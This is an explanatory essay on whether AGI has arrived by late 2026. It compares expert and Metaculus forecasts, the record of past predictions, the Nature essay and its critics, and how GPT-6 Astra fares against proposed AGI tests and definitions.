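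Sarma and colleagues argue that sites like Metaculus probably give earlier dates than surveys because the sites' questions need narrow criteria that somebody can check. Narrow criteria can also delay a date. A model trained on most of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, so the first question could stay open after systems have every ability on its list. In the second question, the written tests are easy for current systems, and the model car task probably accounts for much of the remaining wait.

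The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a more demanding definition of AGI in its survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so slow progress in one occupation could delay the date by years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was using a looser definition when he told an interviewer in spring 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years, but by AGI he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task at a computer, though still with uneven abilities.

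AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

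| Forecast | Who and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
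| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | AI researchers, autumn 2023 | 2116 |

All of these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and those from AI Impacts are three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median estimate of that chance was 80 per cent, so its experts give AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$), and the date by which they think it more likely than not is after 2050.

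The 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts answers is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. They evidently gave very different dates for nearly the same event when the wording led them to picture whole jobs. Correcting for a tenfold overstatement adds 13 months, which is small by comparison.

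### How forecasters have done

Predictions of AGI have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Marcus told a London audience in 2025 that he had been hearing for 25 years that the remaining problems would be solved "next year with a little bit more data".

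Sarma and colleagues describe a moving-horizon bias, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. The evidence for it comes from a limited set of old predictions, but recent surveys still fit it well. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date of 2047 and the experts surveyed in 2026 gave 2050, both 24 years ahead, although the two surveys used different definitions. Metaculus doesn't fit, because its median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026.

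Dario Amodei's forecast has moved slightly later, as AGI forecasts usually do. Anthropic had predicted late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it was 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.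 The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

The people closest to the measurements have also underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50 per cent horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March this already looked much too conservative, as she admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November update puts Astra's horizon at a work week, which is right at her upper figure, though the task set has changed since her forecast. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic either, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

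Some experts may also have underestimated AI's progress on open problems. In 2025 a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI would solve a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30 per cent or less. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, even though a mathematician guided the work, AI solved one 14 years before that date.

Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2022 Marcus argued that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall". A year later GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Astra's is roughly 600 times as long. His defenders can fairly say that he was criticising the idea that bigger models alone would be enough, and that later gains came partly from reinforcement learning. But people who relied on his essay to predict the next four years would have expected much less progress.

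A forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still predict AGI too early. Developers work hard to raise the scores that people forecast, and gaming may explain some of the unexpectedly high results. Under most definitions, AGI also requires abilities that no popular benchmark rewards. An expert who has underestimated scores for five years should therefore raise their forecast for next year's scores, but needs a further argument to move their AGI date earlier by the same amount.

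Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all recently moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this agreement makes the shift more credible. But the methods are less independent than they appear, because surveyed researchers and Metaculus users read the same launch announcements and look at the same METR chart. An inflated score can therefore lead both groups to forecast earlier dates.

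## Whether current systems already qualify as AGI

Some people who think AGI has arrived aren't selling anything related to it. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their essay was titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", according to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026).

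### The argument in Nature

Johnson, writing for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a philosophy news site, both summarise the essay. Its argument has roughly five steps:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It has no sharp threshold.
3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or abilities beyond those of any person.
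4. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do. We should judge machines the same way.
5. By that standard, current models have done enough.

For the last step, the four use a "cascade" of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is passing a Turing test. The middle tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people ever reach the third. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

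The Turing test is the weakest part of this evidence. In a 2025 experiment that Johnson cites, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. But the researchers had told the model to play a particular character, and without that instruction judges took it for the human 36 per cent of the time.

The expert tier is more convincing. Olympiad problems are new each year, so memorised answers can't explain the gold-medal results of July 2025. But the tier doesn't cover everything in the second step, because "almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do" includes learning a colleague's habits over several months, which neither a short chat nor an olympiad tests. The four would answer that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence. We do, but AI systems' abilities are too uneven to support the same inference.

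They answer several objections by removing something from what general intelligence requires:

- Models invent facts, but people misremember too.
- Models have no body, but we would call an alien who spoke to us only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence.
- Models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly.
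- Models need far more data than children, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year.

Each reply is reasonable, but together they describe a system that gives good answers when asked. That may be enough for general intelligence in the everyday sense, but OpenAI's charter also requires autonomy, and for Chollet the chess masters differ in the respect that matters. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly criticizes the four for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

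The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the fourth step. In a comment at Daily Nous, he points out that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. Such a table is impossible in practice, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ sequences of 20 words, and the Earth has only about $10^{50}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but replies that the example still shows that behaviour and intelligence are different things. He is right that the concepts differ, but as an objection to the evidence, the table resembles contamination, since its answers are stored in advance, and new problems are a good protection against contamination.

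### General from the start

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) argues that the language models of the time already qualified as AGI. It compares them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. The paper argues that earlier AI systems were narrow because they did only what engineers had trained them for. It describes the new models as general in five ways: they covered any topic, many kinds of task, several kinds of input such as text and images, and dozens of languages, and they could take instructions for new tasks.

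The last of these is the most important for their argument. One of their examples asks for "equiantonyms", pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters. A model can attempt this without first being trained on equiantonyms, because the user can define the word in the request.

This argument hardly depends on benchmarks, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn against relying on exam scores because developers often train models for the exam. Their claim is also weaker than it sounds. Todd suggests in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-2, a model from 2019, may have been general but weak. If AGI requires only generality, it has existed for years, and its existence is little evidence that a model can do anyone's job.

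### The reply from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (the long version of their reply in *Nature*), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that test performance isn't intelligence and that people who think AGI has arrived have redefined it. According to the paper, AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions, and some later definitions replaced this with benchmark results or economic output.

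The history of the term partly supports them. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg suggested the name "AGI" to researchers planning a book. By then people were calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence", and the group wanted a name for the field's original ambition. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first covered physical tasks such as fixing a car, but most researchers narrowed the term when robotics fell behind.

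But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to defining intelligence by behaviour at all. Their own appeal to history weakens this objection, because they cite with approval Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only the rewards an agent collects, regardless of how it collects them.

Their best evidence that the process matters comes from a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is a real fault, but it is a difference in behaviour, so a test that rewards a justified "I don't know" would detect it. How a system works is useful evidence about how it will behave in untested conditions, but that doesn't make it part of the definition of AGI.

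Marcus himself has since weakened the charge that models only approximate intelligence statistically. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction to Astra. Marcus had long argued that AI needed symbolic models of the world, and he called it vindicating that Astra builds and manipulates them in some of its most impressive work.

The reply's economic evidence is also weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. He multiplied the share of economic activity that he expected AI to affect profitably, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. The first number is an assumption about how much AI will be able to do, which the two sides dispute.

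### Without the gamed scores

If we discard every score that gaming could have raised, we lose the Turing test results, since a change of instructions doubled one of them, and most of the exam results cited as evidence of "PhD-level" problem solving. We still have the definition and the comparison with people, which never depended on scores, along with the machine-checked proofs of open problems and the freelance projects that people graded.

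The *Nature* argument then loses more of its evidence for breadth than for depth. The remaining evidence for expert ability is excellent in mathematics but much thinner in other fields, and the best systems still fail at most of the freelance projects. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim is almost unaffected, because anyone can test it by inventing a task and giving it to a system.

### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

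The AGI Society runs a conference and a journal on AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compares the published evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It starts from the fact that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, doubts that there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general".

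Astra's clearest pass is ARC-AGI-3, where it matched people once it could keep its reasoning between moves. For two older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Language models may pass it too easily, since nobody can explain in detail how they produce even an ordinary paragraph.

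Current systems come closest to failing Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. Astra completed 20.8 per cent of the projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. OpenAI also reports 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Without human scores for comparison, these results don't establish a pass or a fail, but they suggest that the system would still need supervision.

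Other proposed tests require a physical body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, in which a machine enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. The Society also lists benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. It says Astra has results in fields such as programming, science and office work, but it reports none for physical tasks.

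Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the Society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI. The report also stresses that a missing test should not be counted as a failure. The opposite mistake is to credit Astra with other systems' achievements. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it.

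### Ten tasks from a bet

The Society included a list of ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up in December 2024 for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They regarded success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the list when he answered Huang, and Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra still falls below conventional definitions of AGI. The right-hand column below is a rough assessment because the published results rarely match the tasks exactly.

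| Task | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No direct evidence |
| Explain a new novel beyond its literal text | No direct evidence |
| Write short biographies without invented facts | No direct evidence |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong, but only for simple games without time pressure |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a customer |
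| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Indirect: 57.9% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | No direct evidence |
| Write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar | No direct evidence |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Two open Erdős problems, which is well short of this |
| Turn any written proof into a form that software can check | Strong, though "any" is a high standard |

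(The customer is the legal AI company Harvey, whose head of applied research praised Astra in OpenAI's own announcement, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.)

There is therefore strong evidence that Astra can do about two of the ten tasks, and it might do several more if tested. But a capable professional could do only seven of the ten, so reaching eight requires producing at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality with little or no human help. Most people with general intelligence would fail that requirement.

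### Learning that lasts

Hendrycks and colleagues use a fairer standard, a list of ten abilities that a well-educated adult has. They have published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but not for Astra. GPT-5 fell 43 points short of a full score, and 22 of those points were for the three kinds of memory. Astra's results on puzzles and computer use suggest that it would earn some of the other 21.

Storing long-term memories is harder. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns during a task exists only in that session's text and stored reasoning. Huxiu reports that Astra discards the shorthand it invents for each ARC-AGI-3 game and can't build on it in the next task. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, also concludes that Astra's learning "dies with the run". A gap like this rules out AGI under the ten-ability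 definition.

To measure how far saved notes make up for this, one could have Astra play a game on Monday and again in a new session on Thursday, with and without its notes, and count its moves. Good notes might make up most of the difference in a short game. It is much less certain that they can replace a year's experience in a job, since people learn many things at work that they never write down.

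David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares the models' gaps to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which prevents people from forming new memories. He doesn't think such patients lack general intelligence. That seems right, and it is a good defence of the *Nature* essay. But a patient who can't remember yesterday can't hold most jobs without help, so the defence doesn't extend to definitions of AGI based on work.

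### Later models and the verdicts

Models released after Astra have improved some of these results but haven't changed any of the verdicts. Claude Fable 5.2 roughly doubled Astra's score on the Remote Labor Index, but neither it nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate yet for a discovery of the highest rank, but an expert guided the work, and the bet allows little or no human involvement. None of these results tests whether a model retains what it learns from one session to the next.

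| Definition | Verdict in late 2026 | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: competence at tasks nobody trained the system for | Yes, since about 2023 | Models can follow instructions for a new task |
| The *Nature* essay: almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes, if the cascade is a fair sample of them | Expert results on new problems, mostly in mathematics |
| Forrester: "competent" AGI under close supervision | Yes, barely | Astra wrote its own tools while playing unfamiliar games |
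| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across environments | None possible | The formula has no human threshold |
| Morris and colleagues: levels of AGI | At least "emerging"; "competent" is unsettled | Nobody has agreed on the list of tasks |
| Chollet and ARC Prize: learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | Human-level efficiency only in small games with fixed rules |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | No, on present evidence | What a model learns in use doesn't last unless other software saves it |
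| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No | The best system fails on more than half of a sample of freelance projects |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight tasks of ten | Not shown | At least one success must be of prize-winning quality |
| The older sense, with physical work | No | No robot has a person's range of manual skills |

This much disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does, because the dispute would stop if a system had really crossed the threshold. People who require a body would still reject a program that outperformed everyone at every desk job, and people who require only generality were satisfied in 2023. A system that met all ten definitions would end most of the dispute, but it would far exceed what several of those definitions require.

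### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit the result. Forrester makes this charge against Marcus, who helped write the ten-ability definition but answered Huang with the stricter list from his bet. That list was 20 months old by then, so Marcus did not invent it in response to Astra.

An earlier bet is better evidence against Marcus. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would exist by 2029. The five tasks were following a film, explaining a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and formalising proofs, and Musk would have won if AI could do three of them. Two and a half years later, after GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, Marcus made a new bet that required success at eight of ten tasks, three of which called for prize-winning work. The standard for mental work was clearly higher, although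 Marcus had dropped the cooking task, which was probably the hardest for AI, and had agreed the new list with the person betting against him.

One example of a lowered standard for AGI comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Huxiu, a reporter at the Astra briefing asked him whether he was formally announcing AGI. He replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission. A model can meet that standard while falling well short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. The company was more careful, and its official account did not use the term (The Next Web, 2026).

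Huang did something similar in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a successful technology company. Huang said that AGI had been achieved. Barrientos, in *The Billion-Dollar Asterisk*, reports that his examples were viral apps and short-lived successes, and that he conceded that 100,000 AI agents could not build Nvidia. Producing one hit is a lower standard than Fridman's, which included growing and running a company. Huxiu describes an actual business under AI management, a shop in San Francisco, that lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without proper checks.

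Companies can also raise the standard for AGI. In September 2025 Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future GPT-8 would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did it, and Deutsch agreed. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that such a model might still be poor at other things. Altman was describing a sufficient condition for AGI, not a necessary one, so he didn't contradict what Brockman said a year later. Still, their standards are very different for leaders of the same company.

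Changing a standard can be fair. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the psychologist Anna Ivanova observes that people admired a good memory for facts more before they had encyclopedias and the internet. A machine's success can also show that a test was easier to trick than anyone realised. One way to judge a new requirement is to ask whether ordinary people meet it. Nearly every adult remembers what they learned last week, so it's fair to require this of a system that supposedly matches people. Requiring it to win a Pulitzer Prize would be less fair, because very few adults could.

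Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, because early publication prevents people from adjusting them later. That doesn't make the criteria good, though. The first stage requires a system to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, and it is strange to call such a system general.

Publishing a test early also gives developers time to train for it. The "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* avoids this by fixing the procedure and keeping the content secret. A judge designs a work experience lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and doesn't reveal the job in advance to the AI or the skilled person it competes with. This would test memory directly, because the system would have to use what it learned on earlier days. It would also be expensive,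 and success in one job wouldn't show that the system could do others, so a claim that it can do most work would need many judges and many jobs.
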